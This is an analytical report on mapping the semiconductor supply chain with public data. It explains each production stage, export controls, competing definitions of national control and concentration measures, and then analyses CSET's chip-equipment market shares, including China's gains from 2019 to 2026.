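# Mapping the semiconductor supply chain with public data: which firms and countries control each stage

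## How a chip is made and who takes part

The semiconductor supply chain consists of the companies that design, manufacture, package and test computer chips, and the companies that sell them machines, materials and software. No country or region contains all of it. *Global semiconductor value chain*, a primer from the European think tank interface, describes American design companies that rely on factories in Taiwan, which in turn rely on equipment, chemicals and silicon wafers from the United States, Europe and Japan.

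Mapping the semiconductor supply chain means finding out which companies do the work at each stage of production, where they do it and who owns them. A stage is one step with its own suppliers, such as design or packaging. An input is a tool, material, software product or service that a stage needs. Sources classify stages and inputs differently, and so do two reports from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy economies. An annex to the OECD's *Promoting the Growth of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in the Philippines* has four steps, including the making of blank wafers. An annex to its *Promoting the Development of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in Panama* has three steps and counts blank wafers as an input to fabrication. *The Semiconductor Ecosystem*, by the entrepreneur Steve Blank (2022), says there are seven types of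 company but lists eight. These differences determine the rows of any table of shares, so a wafer maker belongs to its own stage in the four-step scheme but is one of hundreds of suppliers in the three-step one.

### One AI chip, from design to server

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor package for training or running AI models. It usually holds one or more logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) with stacks of memory beside them. The processors of NVIDIA, a company in Santa Clara, California, are a convenient example because the annual report that comes with its *Proxy Statement for the 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) names many of its suppliers.

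Chipmaking begins with design. Engineers decide what the chip must do, plan its architecture and check the result on a test bench before manufacturing starts. They use electronic design automation software to manage the billions of transistors and other elements on the chip. To save time, they can license ready-made blocks of circuitry, called IP (intellectual property) cores, for standard functions such as a memory interface or a USB connection. The American company Synopsys is an important supplier of both the software and the blocks, according to *Five quick takeaways on the chip supply chain*, a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University.

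Design needs little machinery, but it accounts for about half of the value added in the whole chain, while design software and licensed blocks together account for about 4%, according to a 2021 Boston Consulting Group estimate that the OECD repeats. No one can design a modern chip without that software and those blocks, so share of value added is a poor guide to dependence here.

The physical chip starts as a wafer. Specialist producers, such as Japan's Shin-Etsu, melt silicon and cool it into a cylindrical, highly ordered crystal, which they slice into discs and polish. Other firms supply etching gases, cleaning fluids, polishing slurries, and photoresist, a light-sensitive coating. Japan's Tokyo Ohka Kogyo is one of the photoresist makers. Hardly any of these firms deal with NVIDIA, which reports that it may buy some materials directly, such as memory and substrates, but that its suppliers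 procure most of the raw materials in its products. A map that starts from the chip designer's own account will therefore miss most of these firms.

Fabrication turns the blank wafer into circuits. It happens in a fab, a factory that makes chips on wafers, and it consists of one cycle that the fab repeats for every layer of the chip:

1. A deposition tool lays a thin film of material on the polished wafer.
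2. Another machine coats the film with photoresist.
3. A lithography machine shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and so exposes some parts of the photoresist and leaves others.
4. An etching tool removes the unwanted material.
5. An ion implanter embeds small amounts of other elements, such as boron or phosphorus, which change how the silicon conducts.
6. The fab strips the remaining photoresist, cleans the wafer and polishes it flat for the next layer.

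A finished chip takes more than 300 process steps, according to *The semiconductor value chain*, a page by the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics. Each type of step has its own machines, which are built by a separate industry. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, makes lithography machines. Because of all this equipment, fabrication accounts for nearly two-thirds of the industry's capital spending, according to the same 2021 estimate. NVIDIA owns no fab and sends its designs to foundries, which make chips designed by other companies. It lists Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung as its foundries.

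Not every fab can make every chip, because manufacturing technology comes in generations, called process nodes. Nodes are named in nanometres, though the names no longer correspond to any physical length on the chip. The OECD places AI accelerators for data centres on the 3, 4 and 5 nm nodes, and a fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography equipment to work at 5 nm or below. Most memory is made on nodes between 6 nm and 22 nm, and many other chips are made on even older nodes.

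A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of memory chips placed right next to the processor. HBM is made separately from the processor, by companies that run their own fabs. NVIDIA buys its memory from SK Hynix and Samsung, both of South Korea, and from Micron of the United States.

The next stage is packaging. For an ordinary chip, this means cutting the wafer into dies, enclosing each die in a protective frame with electrical contacts, and testing it for defects. Assembly, testing and packaging together add only about 5% of the chain's value, according to the 2021 estimate. An AI chip needs advanced packaging, a family of methods that join several chips closely in one package. NVIDIA uses one called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), in which the processor die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on a silicon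 interposer, a thin slab that carries the wiring between them. NVIDIA's paragraph on manufacturing mentions CoWoS without naming the company that performs it, but PolicyRisk's *CoWoS Advanced Packaging (TSMC)*, an entry on a website about supply dependencies, identifies the method as TSMC's own.

Last, a contract manufacturer builds the packaged chips into boards and servers. NVIDIA says it uses Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet to assemble, test and package its final products. AI chips often reach the buyer inside a much larger machine. One 2024 NVIDIA design, for example, connects 72 Blackwell AI chips with 36 general-purpose processors in a single liquid-cooled system.

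### Business models

This division of labour is fairly recent. According to Accenture's *Semiconductor Value Chain Report*, the industry through the 1970s consisted largely of vertically integrated companies, which handled software, hardware, equipment and manufacturing themselves. In the 1980s and 1990s, foundries began to pool orders from many customers, so a new company could design chips without first paying for a factory.

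Some companies are still of the older type, the integrated device manufacturer, which designs, makes and sells its own chips. STMicroelectronics describes itself as one. A "fabless" firm, such as NVIDIA, designs and sells chips but leaves the manufacturing to foundries. Outsourced assembly and test firms (OSATs) cut, package and test chips for other companies; The Fifth Person, an investors' website, gives ASE and Amkor as examples. The OECD adds the "system firm", which designs chips for its own products and services rather than for sale. NVIDIA counts several system firms among its competitors, including Amazon and Alphabet, whose internal teams design AI hardware for their cloud businesses.

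Many companies fit more than one of these categories. NVIDIA's account of its manufacturing lists Samsung as both a foundry and a memory supplier. TSMC is a foundry that also does advanced packaging. An integrated manufacturer may sell spare capacity to fabless firms or send some of its own work to a foundry. It therefore makes sense for a map to treat each pair of company and stage as a separate entry, so that Samsung has one entry for each of its roles.

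### Kinds of chip

The word "chip" covers very different products, all made on wafers. The OECD's *Chips, nodes and wafers* sets out a taxonomy to help governments collect comparable data, with four broad categories: logic, memory, analog and others. Logic chips, such as the calculating part of an AI chip, process information, and memory chips store it. Analog chips handle continuously varying signals, such as sound, temperature or radio waves. Power chips, which analysts often treat separately, switch and convert electric current, for instance between the battery and the motor of an electric car.

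Chip factories (fabs) can substitute for one another only to a limited extent, which matters for who controls each stage. The OECD finds that a fab set up for analog or power chips cannot produce advanced logic or memory, and that different process technologies are not interchangeable even at the same process node. Analog, power and older logic chips tend to come from fabs with mixed capabilities, while a small number of highly specialised fabs dominate advanced logic and standard memory. A country can therefore have a large total chipmaking capacity but no fab that could make an AI chip.

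### Why governments want to know

Shortages first led many governments to study the chip supply chain. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a lack of chips delayed car production in the United States and raised the prices of consumer electronics. A single missing part can hold up a whole product, and few ministries knew which factories made the parts their industries were waiting for. The OECD's *Speaking the same chip language* (2024) reports that governments in an OECD semiconductor network now rehearse such disruptions in tabletop exercises, and it describes a common vocabulary of chip types as a precondition for this work.

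An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send specified goods, software or technology abroad. NVIDIA's annual report describes the American controls on its products. In August 2022 the US government announced licensing requirements that covered two of the company's AI chips, the A100 and H100, for China and Russia. In October 2023 it extended them to more products and more countries. In April 2025 it added the H20, and NVIDIA took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The government granted licences in August 2025 for some H20 sales, which brought in about $60 million, and in February 2026 for small amounts of the newer H200, which had brought in nothing by the time of the report. NVIDIA says it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data-centre computing at the end of its fiscal year 2026, in January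 2026. It also argues that the controls have strengthened its foreign competitors. That may be true, but NVIDIA has an interest in looser rules, so its report is weaker evidence for this argument than for the dates and sums.

Since October 2023 these rules have also required a licence for sales to any company that is headquartered in China or certain other countries, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the buyer itself operates. Officials who enforce such a rule need to know who owns the buyer as well as where the goods are going, while those who draft one need to know whether the buyer could get the same thing from another supplier.

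AI has sharpened both concerns. Developers train large models on many AI chips at once, and NVIDIA says that hundreds of thousands of its processors can work together as a single computer. Few companies can make such chips. According to ETO, the most advanced chips in general are fabricated mainly in Taiwan, with machinery that only the Netherlands and Japan produce. Software and research results can be copied, but every additional AI chip has to come from these few factories. Governments that want to secure, restrict or estimate the capacity to train AI models have therefore turned their attention to the hardware.

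### Where the data come from

No authority keeps a list of all chip fabs, their owners and what they make, and no large public dataset records which companies supply which others worldwide. Commercial databases provide part of this information, but they are expensive, and the financial ones mostly cover large listed firms. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, a study of the world's fabs, had to rely mainly on commercial data and could publish only aggregates, because its agreements with the data providers forbid disclosing firm-level data. According to the study, figures on the industry were until recently collected "by the industry for the industry", with little thought for questions such as where manufacturing takes place.

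Anyone who wants an open map has to assemble it from data that other people gathered for other purposes. There are five main kinds:

- Market shares are estimates, usually from market research firms and trade associations, of how the sales of a product divide among companies or countries; researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compiled an open set of them by hand, which ETO's *Advanced Semiconductor Supply Chain Dataset* documents.
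- Factory records list individual fabs with their location, owner, capacity and technology, and the firms that compile them sell them chiefly to the industry itself.
- Customs records give the value and often the quantity of goods that cross a border, under product codes that governments designed for tariffs and trade statistics.
- Company disclosures, such as annual reports, tell investors about a firm's business and risks, and in doing so may name suppliers, customers and sites, though often without quantities.
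- Patents are public documents in which a company claims an invention, so they indicate who has worked on a technology, whether or not that company ever makes anything with it.

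## Deciding what control means before counting

Each of these kinds of data can support several answers to the question of who controls a stage. For example, US companies accounted for 53.4% of world chip sales in 2025, according to a letter from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US industry's trade group, as summarised in Opportimes' *Top 5 Facts About the U.S. Semiconductor Industry*. But factories in the United States make only about 11% of chips, according to the Wilson Center's *Dependencies in the US Semiconductor Industry*. Both figures can be right, because a company such as NVIDIA sells from California chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. More data would not settle whether the United States controls half of the industry or a tenth of it, because that depends on what ties a product to a country, which quantity the share measures, and how much of the market one counts.

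### Headquarters, factory, owner or law

A headquarters share assigns all of a company's sales to the country where its ultimate parent is based. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, an online tool for browsing the CSET data, uses this method. According to its documentation, the method is less useful for questions about where production happens. Headquarters share is useful for questions about decisions and profits, such as who will choose the site of the next plant or who earns the money that funds the next generation of research.

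A production share counts output by where the factory is, regardless of who owns it. It suits questions about physical disruption, because an earthquake or a blockade can stop every fab in the area, including foreign-owned ones. It also suits questions about tariffs, because duties depend on the goods' country of origin rather than the nationality of the factory's owners.

A headquarters share records only the country of a firm's ultimate parent and ignores minority stakes. CSET notes that the Chinese toolmakers NAURA and AMEC both received money from China's state chip fund, but a table of headquarters shares would list them as Chinese with or without it. Anyone who studies subsidies, screens foreign investments or enforces sanctions needs data on the stakes themselves. The American "50% Affiliates Rule", for example, would extend the restrictions on a blacklisted company to firms in which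 it holds at least half. SIA's *Resources* page lists the comments that the association filed on the rule in October 2025.

Legal reach is the power to forbid a sale, and it is the tie that matters most for export controls. It can extend beyond a government's own companies and factories. Investor.bg's *Рисковете от САЩ и Китай очертават мрачно бъдеще за сектора на чиповете* describes an EU-funded study that counts Washington's ability to block the Dutch company ASML's exports to China among the risks to Europe's chip sector.

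Published tables often mix these ties without labels. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025) reports that the United States has 51% of chip design, 47% of chipmaking equipment, 10% of wafer fabrication and 3% of assembly, testing and packaging. The equipment figure is almost certainly a headquarters share. Isaacs (2025), in testimony to the US Senate that draws on one of the same sources, attributes almost half of the equipment market to companies headquartered in the United States, and adds that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers do much of their manufacturing and research there. The fabrication and packaging figures, however, describe capacity located in the United States, so the difference between 47% and 10% does not measure a gap in American capability.

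### A share of what

Most market shares are shares of revenue, because companies report revenue. Revenue weights each product by its price, which suits questions about commercial strength but can mislead about quantities. According to the SIA's letter, foreign customers account for just over 70% of the American industry's revenue but 85% of its sales by shipment volume. If both figures cover the same sales, the average chip sold at home brings in about 2.4 times as much as the average chip sold abroad. A ministry that wants to know how many products would go without chips in a shortage should count units.

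Capacity measures what factories could make, whether or not they are running, so it suits planning for emergencies and forecasts of output. Value added is a company's revenue minus what it pays its suppliers. It avoids counting the same wafer again at every stage, and it is the right measure for a government that wants to know where the industry earns its income. It is a bad measure of dependence, as the 4% figure for design software and licensed blocks showed earlier.

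It also matters whether a share refers to sellers or buyers. Buyers in China accounted for $49.3 billion of the $135 billion spent worldwide on chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to data from the industry association SEMI in The Industrial's *AI Demand, Advanced Logic and Memory Drive Record Semiconductor Equipment Billings*. That is 37% of purchases, but China's share of supply is far smaller. The purchase share helps estimate how much business toolmakers would lose if governments stopped them from selling to China.

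### The whole market or the part that AI chips use

The 53.4% at the start of this section covers every kind of chip, from power switches to AI processors. A government worried about car production needs figures for the older, cheaper kinds, while one worried about AI needs figures for logic at 5 nm and below, HBM and advanced packaging, which can be quite different from the total. Shares of tool sales also vary by kind. According to CSET, Chinese firms had 7% of sales of deposition tools in 2024 but less than 1% in atomic layer deposition, the most advanced kind.

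Even a narrow tool category does not isolate AI chip production, because it includes every machine of that kind, whatever chips the buyer makes with it. In a smaller market, shares also depend more on the reported revenue of one or two companies, and a few large orders can change the ranking.

### American chipmakers' purchases: 95% or 68%

On 9 October 2026 the SIA published an analysis of the equipment and materials that the American chip industry buys, about $27 billion a year. Companies headquartered in the United States, Europe and Japan supply 95% of this (about $25.7 billion), but only 68% (about $18.4 billion) is "manufactured or assembled" in those regions, according to *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026).

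The method is to count the same purchases twice, once by the supplier's headquarters and once by the country of production. The Spanish technology site Xataka gives examples of companies for which the two differ. The Dutch company ASML also makes machines in Germany, the United States and Taiwan, and two American companies also manufacture in Asia: Applied Materials in Singapore and Taiwan, and KLA in Singapore and China. An ASML machine made in Taiwan changes the comparison, but one made in Germany does not, because Germany and the Netherlands are both in Europe. The drop of 27 percentage points therefore leaves out production that companies have moved within the three regions.

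Most of the breakdown comes from two press accounts. VnEconomy's *Ngành bán dẫn Mỹ phụ thuộc Trung Quốc nhiều hơn số liệu* gives the figures for China and Southeast Asia. An article by 서 (Seo) for the South Korean news agency Newspim, *삼성·SK 美공장 건설비 부담 커질라…美 반도체업계 "관세 낮춰라" 요구*, gives the share of American factories. The last row is the remainder.

| Region | Share of purchases by supplier's headquarters | Share of purchases by place of production |
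|---|---|---|
| United States, Europe and Japan | 95% | 68% (United States alone: 21%) |
| China | about 1% | about 5% |
| Southeast Asia | under 1% | 10% |
| Elsewhere | 3–4% | about 17% |

China's rise attracted the headlines. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, puts the Chinese share at "more than 5%". But China gains only about 4 points when the count moves from headquarters to factories, while Southeast Asia gains more than 9 and the remaining countries about 13. Taiwan probably accounts for much of that last group, given where ASML and Applied Materials have plants. (Xataka words the 10% as if it might include China. VnEconomy's version is more plausible, because it gives a headquarters figure for Southeast Asia as well.)

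The count covers only what chipmakers buy directly, so a tool from Singapore counts as Singaporean even if its motors contain Chinese magnets. The SIA says dependence on China is greater further up the supply chain, where China supplies about 95% of the world's gallium and 85% of its tungsten. The 5% figure is therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate of American dependence on China.

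The $27 billion total is also mostly equipment. North America used $6.2 billion of chip materials in 2025, according to the SEMI figures in Evertiq's *Global semiconductor materials market reached a record $73.2B in 2025* (2026). If the SIA defines its categories in roughly the same way, equipment makes up about three-quarters of the total, and we can infer little about chemicals or wafers from the 68%. That figure also covers more than AI chips, since the buyers Xataka names include Intel, GlobalFoundries and Texas Instruments, which mainly makes analog chips.

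The press accounts leave unclear whose purchases the SIA counted. Xataka and VnEconomy refer to American companies, whereas Newspim refers to what the industry in the United States consumes, which could include the American fabs of TSMC and Samsung. It is also unclear how the SIA assigned a country to a machine with modules from several countries, though Liang and Wang's phrase "manufactured or assembled" suggests that final assembly in a country can be enough to assign the machine to it.

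The SIA has a stake in the result because its members buy these machines and materials, which tariffs make more expensive. By its own count, it represents 99% of the American chip industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of foreign chip companies, according to Opportimes' *U.S. semiconductor companies invest 17% of their revenue in R&D*. The association has estimated that each percentage point of tariff on these goods adds 0.64% to the cost of building an American fab, and it used the October report to ask for lower duties, according to 서 (Seo). It had already lobbied on the subject in May 2025, when it urged the Commerce Department to seek a multi-country agreement on semiconductors (SIA, 2025).

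A low American production share helps this case, since it implies that tariffs fall on goods that buyers cannot get at home. In its letter to the US Trade Representative, which aimed to defend the industry's lead, the SIA instead quoted the headquarters share of 53.4%. The October figures may still be right, since chipmakers know what they pay for and where it ships from, probably better than any outsider does. But someone without a stake in the result should repeat the count. Customs records, in which importers declare the country of origin, would allow a partial check.

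The relevant numbers for the tariff debate are 68% and 21%. The 95% figure is better for a government that wants to know how many of its suppliers answer to allied governments, at least for direct purchases.

### Dry stripping tools and the nationality of Mattson

A change of ownership can change a country's market share even if the same firms keep making the same products. Dry stripping tools, for example, use gas or plasma instead of liquid to remove leftover photoresist from the wafer. The market for them is small, about $300 million in 2024. CSET gives China 35% of it, the same as Japan, and names Mattson Technology as the largest supplier. Mattson is based in the United States, but the Chinese company Beijing E-Town bought it in 2016, so its sales count as Chinese when shares are assigned by the ultimate parent's headquarters.

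Mattson holds between 14 and 28 percentage points of China's 35% share. CSET attributes China's position to three companies, Mattson, NAURA and AMEC. It gives NAURA 7% and publishes no share for the other two, which leaves 28% for Mattson and AMEC together. CSET also ranks Japan's Kokusai second after Mattson, so AMEC must be smaller than Mattson and hold less than 14%.

If Mattson counts as American, China's share falls to between 7%, if AMEC sold almost nothing, and 21%, if AMEC sold nearly as much as Mattson. CSET calls both AMEC and NAURA newcomers, and NAURA reached 7% in its first year, so a share of almost 14% for AMEC would be surprising. If AMEC did as well as NAURA, China would have 14% without Mattson, less than half of the published figure. CSET's 35% is correct by its own definition, but much of it comes from one acquisition.

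China's share rose by 17 points between 2019 and 2024. The purchase of Mattson accounts for none of that rise, because the company already had its Chinese owner in 2019. NAURA's entry accounts for 7 points, and the other 10 must come from Mattson and AMEC.

Whether to count Mattson as Chinese depends on the purpose. For measuring who receives the profits and can direct the company's strategy, Mattson should be classified by its owner, and 35% is the right figure. But whatever Mattson makes in the United States falls under American law, so it should not count as Chinese supply when estimating whether Chinese fabs could still buy stripping tools after an American export ban. The share of NAURA and AMEC is a better guide for that purpose, though using it assumes they could raise their output and do without American parts.

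Arm is a useful second test. It licenses processor designs, has its head office in Cambridge, England, and belongs mostly to SoftBank of Japan, so it is British by head office and Japanese by ultimate parent. Production share hardly helps, because Arm mainly sells licences and other companies' fabs make the chips that contain its designs. In the table that Evertiq reports, the United States has 68% of design software and licensed blocks, the EU 25% and China 3%. The remaining 4%, for everyone else including Japan, looks too small to include Arm. The compilers probably counted it under the EU, although neither its head office nor its owner is there now. A government that wanted to stop Arm from licensing a design to a particular customer would still start with British law.

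### Measuring concentration

Once the shares exist, a single number can summarise how concentrated they are. The simplest is the largest share. Another is the number of suppliers that together hold 75% of the market, counted from the largest down. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) uses every share: it is the sum of the squared percentage shares,

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²,

where s₁ is the first supplier's share in per cent, and so on. A single supplier gives 100² = 10,000, and ten equal suppliers give 10 × 10² = 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index, which makes the result easier to picture.

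Three invented markets show where the measures part:

| Suppliers' shares (%) | Largest share | Suppliers that hold 75% | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 50% | 2 | 5,000 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 70% | 2 | 5,200 |
| 50, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50% | 4 | 3,000 |

The largest share is the same in the first and third markets, but a buyer who loses the main supplier has one alternative in the first and five in the third. The 75% count is the same in the first and second markets. The HHI differs across all three, but only slightly between the first two, even though losing the largest supplier would remove half of the supply in one and 70% in the other.

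Each measure can apply to companies or to countries, and the results can differ widely. If two companies from the same country supply the whole market, the HHI is at least 5,000 by company and 10,000 by country. The Emerging Technology Observatory's tool measures concentration by country. It gives an input the darkest shade if suppliers in one country hold more than 75% of the market, and a medium shade if three or fewer countries hold 75%. Mattson's nationality would affect only a country-level measure.

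Because the HHI squares the shares, small unknown suppliers hardly affect it. CSET's 2024 figures for lithography tools are 79% for the Netherlands and 17% for Japan, which give a country HHI of 6,530. The missing 4% can add at most 16. For dry stripping tools, the two known shares of 35% each give 2,450, but the missing 30% could add up to 900. An HHI calculated from incomplete public data should be reported as a range that shows how much the missing shares could add.

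None of these measures accounts for how quickly buyers could replace a supplier, yet a chokepoint is an input that few suppliers control and that buyers cannot replace within the time that matters. In its October report, the SIA estimates that adequate American capacity for some materials and equipment could take ten years or more to build, and that chipmakers would need another three to four years to approve the new suppliers. An input with that delay and an HHI of 3,000 may be a worse problem than one with an HHI of 8,000 that a rival could start making next quarter. The measures also treat suppliers as independent, even when they all buy a critical part from the same firm.

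### Which definition for which question

| Policy question | What ties the product to a country | Share of what | Which market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who earns the profits and decides on investment? | Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Revenue or value added | The whole stage |
| What would stop if war or an earthquake closed one country's factories? | Place of production | Capacity | The kinds of chip at risk |
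| Which buyers would a tariff hurt? | Place of production | Value of purchases | The inputs that buyers import |
| Which firms should sanctions or investment screening cover? | Ownership, including minority stakes | None: a list of firms | Every firm in the stage |
| Which governments must agree for an export control to work? | Legal reach | Revenue or units of the restricted item | The part that AI chips use |
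| How many AI chips could a country make by itself? | Place of production, adjusted for foreign legal reach | Capacity, then units | The part that AI chips use |

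## Market shares: chipmaking equipment in the open CSET dataset

The CSET dataset covers the whole supply chain but is most detailed on chipmaking equipment, which it divides into dozens of kinds of machine. For most of these, it gives the share of world revenue earned by firms headquartered in each country.

### How a report became a dataset

The figures originally come from tables in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* by Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021). For each kind of machine, they listed the size of the market in 2019, the leading firms, China's share and their own judgement of what Chinese firms could make. The shares came from VLSI Research, a market research firm. In their tables, American companies have 44% of the overall market for fabrication tools, Japanese companies 29%, European companies 23% and Chinese companies 1%.

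In October 2022 the Emerging Technology Observatory turned the report into tables that anyone can download. It also launched the Supply Chain Explorer, which *ETO Supply Chain Explorer* (Arnold, VerWey and colleagues, 2022) describes as a quick orientation for non-experts. Analysts copied the numbers out of the report by hand and looked up the companies again, and a second researcher checked about three-quarters of the company entries. Most of the market shares were still from 2019.

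The next update, in July 2025, replaced most of the 2019 figures with figures for 2024. It also added individual companies' shares where available, as ETO's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* announced, and revised the list of inputs and the country assigned to each company. The equipment figures now came from a database of TechInsights, another market research firm. The Explorer's change log lists no later release, but CSET has since analysed the figures for 2025. Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, published in September, finds that Chinese toolmakers gained further in fabrication tools and lost ground in packaging and test tools.

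Market shares from different releases are not directly comparable. Khan and colleagues gave China 27.4% of the 2019 market for machines that test linear and discrete chips, which are simple analog and power components. CSET now gives China 69% for 2024 and a rise of 24 percentage points since 2019, which implies that the 2019 share was about 45%. Subtracting the old figure from the new one would give a rise of 42 points instead of 24.

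The country assigned to a company can also change between releases. In the 2021 report, China had 97.6% of the market for integrated assembly tools because of ASM Pacific, a company based in Hong Kong. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, which used the release available shortly before the 2025 update, lists Singapore with 98% of the same market. The Observatory had presumably moved ASM Pacific from China to Singapore. CSET's articles are safer for tracking changes over time because they compare years within one set of figures.

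### Five tables and one query

ETO's documentation describes five tables, which share identification codes so that a user can follow an entry from one to another. The dataset uses "input" more broadly than usual, to include processes as well as tools and materials.

| Table | What one row describes | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| inputs | A process, tool or material | Name, type and description; for a process, also its stage |
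| providers | A country or a company | Name and type; for a company, also its headquarters country |
| provision | One provider of one input | The provider's market share, if known |
| sequence | A link between two inputs | Whether one input goes into the other or is a type of it |
| stages | A stage of production | Name and description |

Suppose someone wants to know who supplies physical vapour deposition tools, which vaporise a metal or other material and let it condense on the wafer, and where in production these tools belong. The query has five steps:

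1. Find the tool in the inputs table and note its code.
2. Select every row of the provision table with that code. For 2024, American companies had 86% of the market and Chinese companies about 10%.
3. Look up the providers' codes in the providers table, which separates countries from companies and shows where each company has its headquarters. The Chinese toolmaker NAURA accounts for the whole rise in China's share.
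4. Find the tool in the sequence table. It is a type of deposition tool, and deposition tools go into the deposition process.
5. Return to the inputs table, where the row for the deposition process names its stage, fabrication.

The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong. Each row of the sequence table records either what an input goes into or what it is a type of, but not both. A query that searches only for "goes into" can therefore miss a specialised tool, so it has to move up to the general category first. Some market shares are blank because they were not available, so a blank does not mean zero. A separate column marks suppliers with negligible shares.

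This description of the columns is based on the 2022 release. The 2025 update added company shares and changed the list of inputs, so old scripts may fail on the current files or, worse, match an old code to a category that has changed. Our World in Data, which lists the provision table among its sources, gives the table's licence as CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone republish the shares with credit.

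### Who sold the machines in 2024

CSET's 2025 article reports the following shares of world sales, with the change in China's share since 2019 in percentage points.

| Kind of tool | Largest shares in 2024 | Change for China | Main Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | Near zero | SMEE |
| Deposition, all kinds | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | +6 | NAURA, Piotech, AMEC |
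| Physical vapour deposition | US 86%, China 10% | +9 | NAURA |
| Chemical vapour deposition | US 78%, China 7% | +6 | Piotech, NAURA |
| Dry etching | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | +9 | NAURA, AMEC |
| Polishing | US 60% | +8 | Hwatsing |
| Linear and discrete testing | China 69%, US 16% | +24 | Hangzhou Changchuan, AccoTEST |
| Fabrication-type tools for advanced packaging | US 65%, Japan 15%, China 7% | +4 | NAURA, AMEC |

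Lithography is the exception to China's progress. The Dutch share, which is essentially ASML's, grew by 11 percentage points, and Japan's fell by about as much. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has 4% of the market for i-line machines, which use fairly long-wavelength ultraviolet light and are suited only to old process nodes. Even that share may overstate SMEE's role in making chips, since Khan and colleagues found that its customers used the machines largely for packaging.

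In the other fabrication tools, a few companies account for most of the Chinese gains. NAURA's share of physical vapour deposition rose from 1% to 10%, and NAURA and AMEC each reached about 5% in dry etching, a market worth about $18.5 billion in 2024. In polishing, almost all of the rise came from Hwatsing, founded in 2013 by Tsinghua University's holding company and the city of Tianjin. China's share of polishing tools rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023. The United States tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and CSET considers it almost certain that export controls increased demand for Chinese tools. The timing is consistent with that view, but the shares alone cannot separate the effect of the controls from that of subsidies or better machines.

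China's largest share, 69%, is in linear and discrete testing, which is a very small market. Khan and colleagues put it at $96 million in 2019, compared with $2.7 billion for machines that test systems-on-a-chip, which combine processors and other functions on one die. China had only 5% of that larger market in 2024.

The packaging row, usually called "advanced packaging tools", covers only fabrication-type machines designed for packaging, such as etching and deposition tools. CSET files hybrid bonders and advanced thermocompression bonders, which join stacked dies, under ordinary bonding tools, so anyone interested in HBM has to look up both categories. The American share of the packaging row rose by 28 percentage points in five years, more than any country gained in any major category. TechInsights has renamed the category since 2024, so part of that increase may reflect a change in what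 the category covers.

Exchange rates may explain part of Japan's decline. Japan's share of deposition tools fell by about 5.5 percentage points, and CSET observes that China gained what Japan lost. But the yen also weakened, from about 109 to the dollar in 2019 to about 151 in 2024. If Japanese toolmakers had billed everything in yen and their yen sales had grown as fast as their rivals' dollar sales, the currency alone would have cut their share from 20.5% to about 16%. The more they bill in dollars, the smaller this effect is. Even so, these shares alone are weak evidence that customers replaced Japanese machines with Chinese ones.

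### Figures for 2025 and 2026

The total market for chip manufacturing equipment grew by 13% to $136.2 billion in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. Tavenner finds that China's gains that year were largest in ion implanters, deposition tools, and etching and cleaning tools. Ion implanters are new to this list, and China had less than 2% of that market in 2019 by Khan and colleagues' count. Lithography remained one of China's weakest segments. In assembly, test and packaging, China lost some share in every major category of tool, after gaining in both test and advanced packaging tools between 2019 and 2024. CSET had suggested in 2025 that the earlier gains might make China an important player in packaging, and a year of losses weakens that forecast but does not refute it.

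Many of the other recent figures cover only the Chinese market. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* reports that Chinese suppliers' share of equipment purchases in China rose from 8% in 2021 to 23.2% in 2025, and projects 39% for 2030. These shares will be larger than Chinese suppliers' world shares as long as those suppliers sell mostly in China.

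Buyers in China spent $49.3 billion on equipment in 2025, according to SEMI, and 23.2% of that is about $11.4 billion. If Chinese toolmakers sold nothing abroad, they would have had roughly 8.5% of the $135 billion world market. Exports would raise this estimate, and Yole and SEMI may define the market differently. But the estimate is believable given China's 2024 shares of the large fabrication markets in CSET's figures: at most 4% in lithography, 7% in deposition and 11% in dry etching.

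Market shares differ again when measured by number of machines instead of sales. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese-made tools were about 35% of those installed at fabs in China in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, reports the same 35% along with a share of about 23% by sales. If both figures cover the same year's machines, the average Chinese tool cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one.

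Part of that difference is the mix of products, since the most expensive machines are foreign lithography scanners. Another part is price competition. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* reports that gross margins shrank at all the major Chinese vendors as they competed for orders that used to go to foreign suppliers. The pattern continued in the first half of 2026. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) shows from company accounts that nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue, by 13.9% to 49.1%, but most of the nine did not increase their margins. Revenue shares therefore understate how many foreign machines Chinese firms have displaced.

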